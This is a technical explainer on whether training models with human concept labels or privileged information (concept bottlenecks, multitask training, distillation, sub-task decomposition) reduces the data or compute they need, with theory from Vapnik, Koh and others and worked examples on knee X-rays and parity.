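# Does Training on Human Concept Labels Make AI Models Learn Faster?

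## Concept labels, privileged information and what learning faster means

Concept supervision trains an AI model on concept labels as well as inputs and correct answers. To create these labels, people annotate each training example with human-named properties that connect the input to the answer. The model then learns to predict or use the labels. The usual alternative is end-to-end training, in which the model learns to go straight from input to answer without concept labels.

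Knee X-rays are the standard example. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to grade osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease, on images of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study. The networks predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a severity score that radiologists assign. Radiologists had also scored 18 findings, and Koh and colleagues kept the ten that were common enough to learn from: bone spurs at four sites, hardening of the bone at four sites, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Each training example consists of an image, ten findings and a grade.

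Some people expect such findings to speed learning. A network trained only on the grade must discover that spurs and a narrow joint space matter, while the findings identify these features directly. Others expect the findings to confine the model to the human ontology, the set of categories into which people divide a subject. A model that must work in radiologists' terms cannot use a sign of disease in the image if radiologists have no name for it.

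The disagreement matters for the alignment tax, which is the capability, compute or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer or easier to oversee. Some models are interpretable by design: developers build and train them so that their internal variables have human-readable meanings, instead of explaining the models afterwards. Using human concepts in such models adds to the tax if it slows their learning or limits their capability. Faster learning would reduce the tax and could even produce a net gain.

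### A teacher who is present only in training

An earlier version of the claim that concepts speed learning appears in *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009), which proposed that a teacher could give a learning machine explanations, comments and comparisons along with the correct answers. Vapnik and Vashist first called this extra material hidden information and later privileged information. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) justify the idea by citing the common belief that human students need far fewer examples than any machine, and suggest that teachers account for part of the difference.

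In the classical setting, the training data are pairs (x, y), where x is the input and y is the answer. With a teacher, they become triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is whatever information the teacher adds. The goal is still a rule that predicts y from x alone with as few errors as possible. Vapnik and Izmailov specify that x\* is available during training but never when the rule is used. For instance, if the task is to predict how a patient will fare three weeks after surgery, x is what doctors know before the operation, and x\* can include complications during it, which hospital records contain only for past patients. If x is a biopsy image, x\* can be the pathologist's written report.

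One experiment from the 2009 paper used something close to concept labels. According to Gavrilov's (2012) lecture slides, *SVM+*, the task was to tell handwritten fives from eights in images of 10 by 10 pixels. An independent expert wrote a poetic description of each digit, and the researchers turned each description into 21 scores for properties such as "two-part-ness", tilt to the right and aggressiveness.

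Privileged information need not be conceptual. Vapnik and Izmailov's examples include the later movements of an exchange rate, which are available in historical data but not to someone making a forecast. *Transfer and Marginalize* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) uses privileged information to account for wrong labels. If an annotator answers at random, knowing who labelled each example lets the training procedure give that annotator's labels less weight. A gain from extra training information is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the meaning of human concepts helped.

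A good teacher is supposed to lower sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. The confidence level is needed because training examples are drawn at random, and an unlucky draw can mislead any method. For example, a certain number of X-rays might be enough for 95 training sets out of 100 to yield a model whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest this type of model can reach. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that more examples are needed when the error target is stricter, the required confidence is higher or the learner has a richer set of rules to choose from. The error target is relative to the best model of that type, and requiring a model to reach its prediction through ten findings changes how well the best one can do.

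### Four ways to use the labels

The most restrictive arrangement is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues make one out of an ordinary network by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and penalising each unit when it departs from its label. They compare three training schemes:

- An independent bottleneck trains one part to predict findings from images and another to predict the grade from the radiologists' true findings. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
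- A sequential bottleneck trains the image part first, then fits the grading part to its predictions, mistakes included.
- A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once on a weighted sum of grading error and concept error.

With almost no weight on the concepts, the joint scheme is effectively end-to-end training, and with a very large weight it approaches the sequential scheme. At intermediate weights, training can shift concept values away from their labels where that improves the grade prediction. This creates a risk of leakage, where predicted concept values carry information about the answer that isn't part of the concepts' meaning. For example, a spur score of 0.73 instead of 0.71 could come to signal something about the knee unrelated to spurs.

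In multitask training, one network predicts the findings and the grade side by side from shared internal layers, so the grade doesn't have to depend on the findings. The concept labels can still shape those layers, and any improvement in predicting the grade comes from that effect.

A bottleneck with a side channel still uses the predicted concepts to reach the answer, but adds a path for information outside them. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many published designs share this structure. With the side channel, the concept set no longer limits accuracy, but in the extreme the final stage can make predictions without using the concepts at all. They tested for this by replacing the side channel's content with a value independent of the input and counting how often the prediction stayed the same.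 When models were trained for accuracy alone, their predictions depended heavily on the side channel, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and it leaves no concepts in the final model. In *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015), a teacher model learns to predict the answer from the privileged information. A student model then learns to predict a mixture of the true answers and the teacher's probabilities from the ordinary input. In the knee example, the teacher would predict the grade from the ten findings, and for some patient it might put 60% on one grade and 40% on the next. The student would then learn that this knee is a borderline case, which the grade alone wouldn't show.

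| Arrangement | What determines the answer in use | Effect of correcting a predicted concept | Does the concept set cap accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | Predicted concepts only | Can change the answer | Yes, unless values leak |
| Multitask training | Shared internal layers | None | No |
| Bottleneck with side channel | Predicted concepts and side channel | Can change the answer, less so if the side channel dominates | No |
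| Distillation | A student that reads only the input | None, as the student predicts no concepts | Only so far as the student copies a limited teacher |

In all four arrangements the radiologists' labels are privileged information in the strict sense, provided that nobody supplies findings when the model is in use. Lopez-Paz and colleagues say that labels from other tasks on the same inputs qualify, and *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), a paper on image classifiers, lists both auxiliary supervision and bottlenecks among the ways deep networks exploit such information. The bottleneck qualifies even though its concepts stay visible, because the model has to predict them from the image and those predictions add no information that the image lacked. Predicting privileged information can be difficult. Lopez-Paz and colleagues think it is harder to predict a pathologist's report from a biopsy image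 than to classify the image as cancerous or healthy, though ten scored findings are a much easier target than a report.

Concept labels are no longer privileged information once a person corrects the model's concept values during use. Koh and colleagues designed their models to allow such corrections. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can correct the value, and the model recomputes the grade. The corrected model then has information that the end-to-end model lacks when it makes its prediction. Its accuracy after corrections may be valuable to a hospital, but it isn't evidence that the labels made learning faster.

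### Four meanings of "faster"

Learning faster most often means needing fewer examples. Koh and colleagues call this data efficiency and measure it by retraining each model on random fractions of the data. On the knee X-rays, one bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the full dataset matched the end-to-end model. But each image with concept labels comes with eleven human judgements (ten findings and a grade) instead of one, so a quarter of the images still contains 2.75 times as many judgements as the full set with grades alone.

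Needing fewer training steps is different from needing fewer examples. A step is one adjustment of the model's parameters, normally based on a small batch of examples, and training usually passes over the same examples many times. The knee experiments used 21,340 training images in batches of eight for up to 30 passes, or about 80,000 steps. Concept labels could reduce the number of passes without reducing the number of images needed, or the other way round.

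Compute, the amount of calculation, depends on the number of steps and how much calculation each one takes. Concept supervision can reduce the number of steps and still increase total compute, because the extra components also need compute. Distillation, for example, trains two models. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds a side channel whose variables respond when a person corrects a concept. To do this, the model learns a table of dependencies that grows with the square of the number of variables. The overhead can also be small. Collier and colleagues report that their method adds minimal training time and no overhead when the trained model is used.

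The last measure is total cost, including annotation. Koh and colleagues point out that a new training example in medicine may require an invasive procedure on a patient, whereas a doctor who is already looking at an image can add findings fairly cheaply. If labels cut the number of examples needed to a quarter, they save money as long as the findings for one image cost less than three times as much as the image and its grade. If labels cut the number by only a third, the findings must cost less than half as much as the image and its grade.

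Some kinds of privileged information are much harder to get than others. Past exchange rates are already recorded, while the three-dimensional structure of a protein, which Gavrilov gives as privileged information for classifying proteins by their amino-acid sequence, is slow and difficult to obtain. Language models can now write some concept labels, which reduces the annotation work, but *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still counts methods that use such labels as supervised. The survey separates them from methods that find concepts using only the task's answers, which need no concept annotation but also have no human concept labels that could speed up learning.

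Inexpensive labels can be of low quality. A single radiologist read most of the knee findings, and the Initiative scored most of them only in participants who had reached a threshold grade in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues set the missing findings to zero for everyone else, as earlier work had done.

### Why the answer can change with the amount of data

More training examples reduce the error that comes from having too little data, but not the error that comes from the limits of what a model can express. Ontology bias is error of the second kind, and it arises when the supervised concepts leave out or wrongly define something the task needs.

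Marcou and colleagues deliberately created a severe shortage of concepts. Their animal dataset has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 concepts. With all 85, a strict bottleneck identified 92.3% of animals correctly, against 92.9% for an end-to-end network. With only nine, the bottleneck fell to 68%, while the end-to-end network stayed at 92.5%. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached 76%, so even flawless concept prediction would have left most of the gap. A strict bottleneck cannot distinguish two animals that share all nine values. Adding a side channel brought accuracy back to about 92%.

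Missing concepts cap a model's accuracy, but other problems can keep it below that cap. When the same researchers cut a bird dataset from 112 concepts to 22, the classifier given the true concepts scored 85%, compared with 65% for the end-to-end network. The strict bottleneck scored only 48%, mainly because it had to predict the 22 concepts from photographs. That difficulty lowered its accuracy more than the missing concepts did. The 85% is inflated, though, because the bird labels describe species rather than individual photographs and so reveal part of the answer.

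The bird labels also show how concepts can misrepresent a subject. Some annotators called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species, so the labels lost real differences between males and females and between adults and young.

Some errors that look like ontology bias come from a final stage that is too simple. Debot and Marra give the example of an answer that is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but a final stage that can only add up weighted concepts cannot compute it. A more flexible final stage can, without any new concepts.

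Both expectations about the knee findings can therefore be right about the same model. When images are scarce, most of the error comes from the shortage, and concept labels can reduce that error enough for a strict bottleneck to outperform an end-to-end model despite some ontology bias. As images accumulate, the end-to-end model learns from them what the labels would have taught it, and the bottleneck's remaining error becomes a disadvantage. Lopez-Paz and colleagues likewise conclude that a teacher helps most when data are scarce. Multitask training and side channels avoid the cap in principle, so a developer might keep the early gain without the later loss, if the gain persists when concepts and answer are less tightly linked.

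A strict bottleneck suits knee grading because radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the findings should contain nearly all the information the model needs. If the task were to predict how much the knee hurts, the same ten findings might not be enough.

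## Theory: how concept labels change the number of examples needed

How many examples a good teacher can save depends on how quickly error falls as examples accumulate. In the statistical theory that Vladimir Vapnik developed with Alexey Chervonenkis, that speed depends on whether any rule available to the learner classifies every training example correctly. If one does, the upper bound on error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples; otherwise it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. In an illustration by Vapnik and Izmailov, reaching the same bound takes 320 examples at the fast rate and 100,000 at the slow one. Both bounds also loosen as the set of rules gets richer, as measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination.

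The rates differ because a single mistake can rule out a candidate rule only when a perfect rule exists. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time has about one chance in a hundred of getting 460 random examples right, so a learner looking for a perfect rule can discard it quickly. If even the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, the learner has to compare error rates instead, and an error rate near 20% measured on 1,600 examples has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Halving that standard deviation takes four times as many examples.

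### Slack variables and the oracle teacher

Vapnik's argument for privileged information concerns support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Let each example be a vector z of N numbers with a class y of +1 or −1. Training finds weights w and an offset b that satisfy y(w·z + b) ≥ 1 for every example, and picks the smallest such w because it gives the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest examples.

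When no boundary satisfies all these conditions, training relaxes them to y(w·z + b) ≥ 1 − ξ, where the slack ξ ≥ 0 is how far an example falls short of the original condition. An example with slack between 0 and 1 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin, and one with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. Training minimises the size of w plus a penalty on the total slack.

With a perfect boundary, n examples have to determine only N weights. Without one, they also have to determine n slacks, one per example, so the unknowns outnumber the examples however much data there is. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that this is why learning is slower without a perfect boundary.

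To support the guess, they imagine an oracle teacher who supplies the slack for each training example, which is the shortfall it would have under the best available rule. The best rule satisfies every condition once it is adjusted for this slack, so the task is again to find a rule that fits perfectly, and a single violation is enough to reject a candidate. The error of the chosen rule then approaches that of the best rule at the fast rate, 1/n.

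Real teachers don't know the slacks, but they can supply privileged information x\*, from which the learner estimates the slacks using what Vapnik and Izmailov call a correcting function. Suppose the knee task were only to separate severe from mild arthritis. An ordinary support vector machine would have one slack for each of the 21,340 training images, while a linear correcting function of the ten findings has 11 parameters. The fitted function could assign larger slacks to knees with a narrow joint space but no bone spurs, for example, if those knees turned out to be hard to classify.

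The guarantee for this realistic version has two parts. The first is proportional to the combined VC dimension of the decision rules and the correcting functions, and it shrinks at the fast rate. The second is the share of cases in which the learned correcting function allows a mistake. In standard situations, this share approaches its best value only at the slow rate, so having to learn the correcting function can make the overall rate slow again. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that a sufficiently intelligent teacher can choose information that avoids this.

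### What the privileged information has to satisfy

Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, replaced this guess with explicit conditions. Their method, Privileged ERM, extends empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the practice of choosing the rule with the lowest error on the training data. It chooses a decision rule and a correcting function together. It penalises the losses that the correcting function predicts, and also any loss of the decision rule that exceeds the prediction. They prove that the method approaches the best decision rule at rate 1/n, once n is large enough, under three assumptions:

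- For at least one correcting function, some decision rule has a loss no higher than the predicted loss on every possible example.
- One such correcting function predicts the best decision rule's loss exactly, on every example that can occur.
- If a correcting function has a lower average loss than that one, every decision rule exceeds its predictions by at least some fixed amount on average.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy. In the knee example, the findings would have to show exactly where the best image-based rule goes wrong. They could not do so if the rule goes wrong because an image is blurred, since none of the ten findings records blur. When the assumption fails, the guaranteed error still falls at rate 1/n, but towards the error of the best usable correcting function, which can be higher than that of the best decision rule. More data does not remove this difference, so poorly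 chosen privileged information can produce an effect much like ontology bias.

Pechyony and Vapnik also construct a case where a teacher provably helps. The inputs are four points on a line, and the best threshold rule has an error of 1/4 − 2ε, where ε is a small number. A rival rule with a very different threshold has an error of 1/4 + ε. Ordinary learning has difficulty distinguishing the two rules, and its fast-rate guarantee applies only when the number of examples, n, exceeds 1/(18ε²), or about 55,600 for ε = 0.001. With well-designed privileged information from the teacher, the learner improves at rate 1/n with far fewer examples. However, the teacher in this case is a mathematical construction rather than a person naming concepts.

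Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in the 2010 analysis and a more general limit. They studied the zero-one loss, which counts each mistake as one and each correct answer as zero. With this loss, the correcting function selects which training examples the learner should ignore. The method minimises the number of ignored examples plus the number of mistakes on the rest.

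Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem equals the sum of the dimensions of its two parts, the decision rules and the filters. Sharoni and Sabato give a counterexample with three training examples, four decision rules and four filters. The rules and the filters each have VC dimension 1, but the combined problem has VC dimension 3. The corrected upper limit on the combined dimension is about 13.77(d + d\* + 1), where d is the dimension of the decision rules and d\* that of the filters. This still grows in proportion to d + d\*, so the correction by itself makes the constant worse but doesn't change the 1/n rate.

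A more serious and general limit is that the ignored examples and remaining mistakes together can never number fewer than the training mistakes of ordinary ERM. The guarantee can therefore improve only through faster convergence, and the learner also needs data to learn the filter. Sharoni and Sabato show that the worst-case guarantee for Privileged ERM can match or beat the ordinary one only if d\* is at most about 2.25 times d. Their conditions for ensuring an improvement are stricter. The filter must remove exactly the examples that the decision rules cannot get right, its dimension can be at most d, and few mistakes may remain. These conditions never hold when ordinary learning already fits the training data perfectly.

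The theory therefore gives no general guarantee for rich privileged information, such as a high-resolution scan of an image the model will see only at low resolution. The outlook is better for concept labels because there are few of them. Linear rules on ten findings have a VC dimension of 11, far below that of a network that reads X-rays. The limit also applies only to worst cases, to one algorithm and to the zero-one loss.

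But concept labels that meet the capacity limit aren't necessarily useful in this way. Sharoni and Sabato describe a 2014 result by Lapin and colleagues on SVM+, the support vector machine with a correcting function. A support vector machine that gives each training example its own weight can reproduce any solution that SVM+ finds, but SVM+ can't reproduce every solution that the weighted machine finds. The slack mechanism therefore uses privileged information to set how much each example counts. This suits information about unreliable annotators better than it suits labels for bone spurs, which are useful mainly because bone spurs help determine the grade.

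### A linear model of the bottleneck

Vapnik and Izmailov describe a second mechanism, knowledge transfer, which applies what is learned from the teacher's explanations to the rule that works on ordinary inputs. A concept bottleneck is closer to this mechanism, since the model learns to predict the explanation and then bases its answer on that prediction. Koh and colleagues analyse a simple concept bottleneck in which every relationship is linear.

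In Koh and colleagues' setup, the input consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance σC², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σY². The end-to-end model fits the answer to the inputs by least squares, and the independent bottleneck fits both of its stages the same way. They compare the models' excess errors, the amount by which each model's mean squared error exceeds the lowest that any rule using the inputs could achieve.

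In least squares with many examples, excess error is roughly the number of weights times the noise variance, divided by n. The comparison follows from applying this to each fit:

1. The end-to-end model estimates d weights. Neither the concept noise nor the answer noise is predictable from the inputs, so its excess error is about d(σC² + σY²)/n.
2. The bottleneck's first stage estimates d weights for each concept, but only the concept noise disturbs it. Koh and colleagues scale the weights on the concepts so that their squares sum to one, and the first stage then adds about dσC²/n to the error in the answer.
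3. The second stage estimates only k weights, one per concept, and adds at most about kσY²/n.
4. A further term comes from errors in both stages together. It shrinks as 1/n², so it disappears from the comparison as n grows.

Dividing the bottleneck's excess error by the end-to-end model's gives

bottleneck excess error / end-to-end excess error ≤ ((k/d)σY² + σC²) / (σY² + σC²).

With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σY² = 1 and σC² = 0.1, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.10, so the bottleneck has at most about a tenth of the excess error. With the two noise levels swapped, the ratio is (0.001 + 1)/1.1, or about 0.91, and the advantage almost disappears. A large advantage therefore requires both few concepts and inputs that predict the concepts with much less noise than the concepts predict the answer.

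Even when the approximations give the bottleneck a tenth of the excess error, it can need more than a tenth of the examples to reach a given error. Its first stage has to estimate 1,000 weights for each concept, and least squares cannot do that with fewer than 1,000 examples, so the exact formulas have n − d − 1 where the approximations have n. With inputs of variance 1 and the favourable noise levels, reaching an excess error of 0.1 takes about 12,000 examples end to end and about 2,050 with the bottleneck, roughly a sixth as many. Reaching 0.01 takes about 111,000 end to end and 11,900 with the bottleneck, which is close to a tenth.

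The proof also uses separate datasets of n points each for the two stages, but only n points for the end-to-end model. If that model could use all 2n points, its excess error would halve and the ratios would double to about 0.20 and 1.82, so the bottleneck would do worse than the end-to-end model in the unfavourable case. This objection doesn't apply when every example has an input, concept labels and an answer, because both stages can then use the same n examples. The leading terms don't change, since the two kinds of noise are independent. Separate datasets can even be an advantage, because the second stage needs no inputs. For example, a hospital could fit it to old records of findings and grades even if it had lost the images.

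Concept noise in this model is real variation in a concept that the input doesn't reveal but that still affects the answer. An annotator's mistake, by contrast, changes the concept label but not the answer. If the concept labels contain many mistakes, the independent bottleneck's second stage learns to give the concepts too little weight, and more data won't correct this. In the linear case, a sequential bottleneck avoids the problem by fitting the second stage to predicted concepts, in which the mistakes largely average out.

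It is unclear whether the knee data meet the noise condition. Two expert readers graded each X-ray, with a procedure for settling important disagreements, while most of the findings had only one reader. The grades therefore probably contained less annotator error than the findings.

In this derivation, the gain comes from replacing a noisy training signal with a few cleaner ones that carry the same information. Any k measurements with these properties would work equally well, whether or not a human could understand them. With a single concept, the label is a less noisy version of the answer, and averaging several radiologists' grades might have much the same effect. The theorem therefore supports concept labels only where human concepts happen to be compact and easy to predict.

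### When the concepts leave something out

Koh and colleagues' proof leaves out ontology bias because they assume that the concepts carry everything in the input that matters for the answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that expert-defined concepts may not. A small extension of the linear model illustrates what happens when they don't, though it is not a published theorem.

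Suppose the answer also depends on a part of the input that is unrelated to the concepts, and that this part contributes variance β to the answer. The end-to-end model can learn it like everything else, so its excess error remains about dσ²/n, where σ² = σC² + σY². The bottleneck cannot represent it at all. Its excess error is about r·dσ²/n + β, where r is the ratio from the previous calculation, and the β never shrinks. The two errors are equal when

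n = (1 − r)dσ²/β.

With r = 0.1, d = 1,000, σ² = 1.1 and β = 0.05, that comes to 19,800 examples. If the inputs have variance 1, this β is about 5% of the variation in the answer that the inputs can predict.

| Training examples | End-to-end excess error | Bottleneck excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.220 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.061 |
| 19,800 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 50,000 | 0.022 | 0.052 |
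| 200,000 | 0.006 | 0.051 |

The bottleneck has a third of the end-to-end model's excess error at 5,000 examples, but about nine times the end-to-end model's excess error at 200,000. An experimenter who tested only one of these sizes could conclude that concept labels help or that they hurt, depending on the size chosen.

Improving the labels until r fell to zero would raise the crossing point only from 19,800 to 22,000, while improving coverage enough to cut β from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise it to 99,000. A developer who expects to collect a lot of data should therefore look for missing concepts before improving the accuracy of existing labels.

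The crossing comes earlier if the end-to-end model is pretrained. Koh and colleagues started with image networks that other researchers had trained on everyday photographs, so the networks did not have to learn basic visual features from scratch. If such pretraining reduced the problem to 100 useful input features, the same formulas would put the crossing at about 1,800 examples. Nobody knows the right values of d and β for a real image network, so these figures illustrate how the trade-off works but don't predict where the crossing falls on X-rays.

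A side channel removes the cap, but if it is unrestricted, this linear model also loses the gain from concept labels. The predicted concepts are weighted sums of the inputs, so least squares on the inputs and predicted concepts together finds the same rule as least squares on the inputs alone. Multitask training has the same problem because least squares fits each output separately, so adding concepts as extra outputs leaves the weights for the answer unchanged. To benefit from concept labels, the model needs a constraint that ties the answer to the concepts, such as a narrow shared layer or a penalty on the side channel.

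Penalizing the side channel can preserve much of both advantages, because the penalty keeps the channel small while data are scarce and lets it grow as data accumulate. If the missing part of the answer is spread evenly over the inputs, a well-tuned penalty would reduce the excess error at 19,800 examples to about 0.03, compared with 0.056 for either of the other models. However, the penalty is another setting to tune, and a poor choice moves the result towards that of one of the other two models.

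### Bayesian results for linear networks

Least squares picks a single set of weights. Bayesian learning averages the predictions of many sets, counting those that fit the data better more heavily. In *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, Hayashi and Sawada (2023) analyze how concept supervision affects Bayesian learning in a linear network with one hidden layer. They measure error by how far the predicted probability distribution is from the true one. When the number of examples n is large, the expected error is about λ/n, where the learning coefficient λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

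For a simple model in which every set of weights describes a different distribution, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks, different sets of weights usually can describe the same distribution. For example, if a network multiplies the input by one table of weights and the result by another, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. This redundancy lowers λ, so networks can generalise better than their number of weights suggests.

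A bottleneck removes the redundancy because the first table has to produce the labelled concepts and can no longer vary freely. Hayashi and Sawada prove that with N inputs, K concepts and M outputs, λ becomes K(M + N)/2, which is half the number of weights. Multitask training leaves the hidden layer free, so the formula for an ordinary network still applies, but the K concepts count as additional outputs, which changes the size of the error.

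Hayashi and Sawada (2024) state in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* that the bottleneck restricts the network's parameters and lowers its generalization performance. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and one output, their formulas give λ = 5,005 for the bottleneck, while an ordinary network with ten hidden units has λ = 500.

This tenfold disadvantage and the tenfold advantage in Koh and colleagues' analysis measure different errors. Koh and colleagues count only the error in the answer. Hayashi and Sawada also count errors in the concepts, so their bottleneck model has to get eleven outputs right, and each concept needs its own 1,000 weights. The Bayesian result therefore applies to learning the concepts and the answer together, and doesn't show whether concept labels help a model learn the answer.

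Bottleneck and multitask models are easier to compare because both predict the concepts and the answer. In the same example, a multitask network with ten hidden units also has λ = 5,005, and one with 50 hidden units has λ = 5,025. Multitask training does better when concepts overlap. If only five independent patterns in the input underlie the ten concepts and the answer, the multitask network with ten hidden units has λ = 2,530, while the bottleneck stays at about 5,000. The multitask network has the lower λ because it can learn each pattern once and reuse it.

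Hayashi and Sawada (2024) study a partial bottleneck, in which some hidden units have concept labels and others can learn any useful feature. This is a form of side channel. They prove that its error is no higher than that of a full bottleneck with the same number of hidden units. If five of the ten hidden units in the example are unlabelled, λ is at most about 3,000. Much of the reduction in λ comes from having five fewer concepts to predict, though, and they note that the two models use different numbers of labelled concepts. Their result is a good reason not to label every hidden unit, but it does not separate the benefit of flexible units from that of predicting fewer concepts.

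### Choosing which concepts to label

A larger concept set leaves out less, but it also gives the model more to learn. In the linear example, going from 10 concepts to 100 raises r from 0.10 to 0.18. At 10,000 examples, this adds about 0.009 to the excess error, so the 90 new concepts are worthwhile if they reduce β by more than that. At 100,000 examples, they need to reduce it by only 0.0009. The best number of concepts therefore grows with the amount of data.

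The formula treats all concepts as equally easy to learn, but real concepts vary in difficulty. Koh and colleagues left out the eight rarer knee findings, such as cysts and calcium deposits in cartilage. Each was absent from at least 95% of the training images, and adding them to the bottleneck made the predicted grades less accurate. A radiologist would still consider a cyst informative, but a concept is useful only if the model can also learn it from the available examples.

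*A Theoretical Design of Concept Sets* (Luyten and van der Schaar, 2024) develops a general theory along these lines. It identifies two core properties of a concept set, expressiveness and "model-aware inductive bias". Roughly, the first is what the concepts can convey about the task, and the second is how well they suit the model that learns from them. Luyten and van der Schaar use the theory to pick informative concepts that don't duplicate one another. In their experiments on two image datasets, the resulting bottlenecks outperformed models that worked directly from a pretrained network's internal features, particularly when data were scarce. This agrees with the crossover calculation, where the advantage also appears at small n.

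*Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) proves guarantees on how many concept labels a model needs to learn the intended concepts correctly. A method that needs few concept labels could still need many examples of inputs and answers to learn the final task.

Two newer papers give bounds for bottlenecks with extra constraints. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) analyses a restriction on how a bottleneck represents its concepts. The restriction leaves fewer possible models, which lowers the part of the error bound that comes from limited data, but it may also make the model fit the data less well. The paper states that a smaller set of models does not guarantee better accuracy. Since the benefit shrinks as 1/√n and the loss of fit may not shrink, this constraint too can improve accuracy with little data but reduce it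 with a lot.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the concepts carry about the input. It uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares the learned distribution over a network's weights with one fixed before training. The paper derives a tighter bound for its compressed model than for an ordinary bottleneck, but the comparison leaves out some terms. A tighter upper bound on error also doesn't prove that the error is lower. Both papers compare one bottleneck with another, so neither shows that concept labels beat end-to-end training.

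All these results assume that the learner can find the best rule its data support. Training a deep network is a search that may fail to find that rule. Concept labels could make the search easier even when they don't change the number of examples needed in principle. Sharoni and Sabato raise this possibility for privileged information that identifies outliers. In practice, training minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, and ignoring outliers could bring that substitute closer to the real objective. The difficulty of the search matters even more when the labels describe the successive steps of a computation, as in chain-of-thought training.

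## Theory: supervising the intermediate steps of a computation

A worked solution is a series of concept labels in a fixed order. Each step gives a fact about the problem, such as the running total in a long sum, and later steps build on it. Labels for the steps let a learner study one short step at a time instead of having to infer the whole sequence from the final answer.

### Testing a driving system part by part

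Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, compare two ways to build a car that keeps its lane on a highway and adapts its speed to the traffic. End-to-end training teaches one network to turn camera and radar signals into steering and acceleration commands. Semantic abstraction splits the system into modules with clear meanings. One module detects vehicles in the camera image, another detects them by radar, and a third combines their results. Other modules find the lanes, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out.

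Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof concerns testing a system, not training it. A tester needs on the order of 1/ε examples to tell a failure rate of ε from one of 2ε, because a much smaller test would probably show no failures in either case. They expect training to need several orders of magnitude more examples than testing, but they don't prove this.

Modules help because many accidents require several things to go wrong at once. For example, a car may hit another vehicle only if the detector misses that vehicle and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Suppose three failures have to coincide, each has a probability of one in a million, and the earlier failures raise the probability of a later one by at most 10%. The combined probability is then at most 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Testing an end-to-end system to that standard would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. With modules,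 the paper's formula gives 95% confidence after about 16 million examples, provided none of the three failures occurs in any of them.

Nearly all of this saving comes from the 10% assumption, which 16 million examples are too few to check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend it by pointing out that vehicles in a dangerous position are close and therefore easy to detect, and that unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. But the camera and the radar might tend to miss the same unusual vehicles. If the camera missed half of the vehicles that the radar missed, a radar failure would make a camera failure 500,000 times as likely, rather than 1.1 times.

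The formula also leaves a remainder for accidents that happen while every module works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre suddenly exploding, and assume that the probability of such events is close to zero. But the remainder also includes any hazard that the designers failed to name, so ontology bias is still an untested risk here. Bounding the remainder again takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

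### Parity and other tasks with easy steps

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves a result about learning, with parity as its main example. Given a string of bits, the network must determine whether the number of ones among half of them is odd or even, without being told which half. Neural networks normally learn through many small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, but parity gives almost no indication of which adjustments would help. With 64 input bits, for example, a candidate rule that uses 31 of the 32 relevant bits is correct on exactly half of all inputs, no better than guessing.

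Sub-task decomposition adds labels for the parities of smaller sets of bits. In the 64-bit case, the labels first give the parity of each of 16 pairs of relevant bits, then of eight groups of four, and so on up to the answer. To learn one of the first labels, the network has to find the right pair among 2,016 possible pairs. Without the labels, it has to find the right set of 32 bits among 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets.

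Wies and colleagues analyse a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. In training, the network receives the correct earlier steps, but in use it receives its own predictions of them. They prove that the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. If each of the 31 steps is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time. The number of examples and updates needed for training grows only polynomially with the length of the input.

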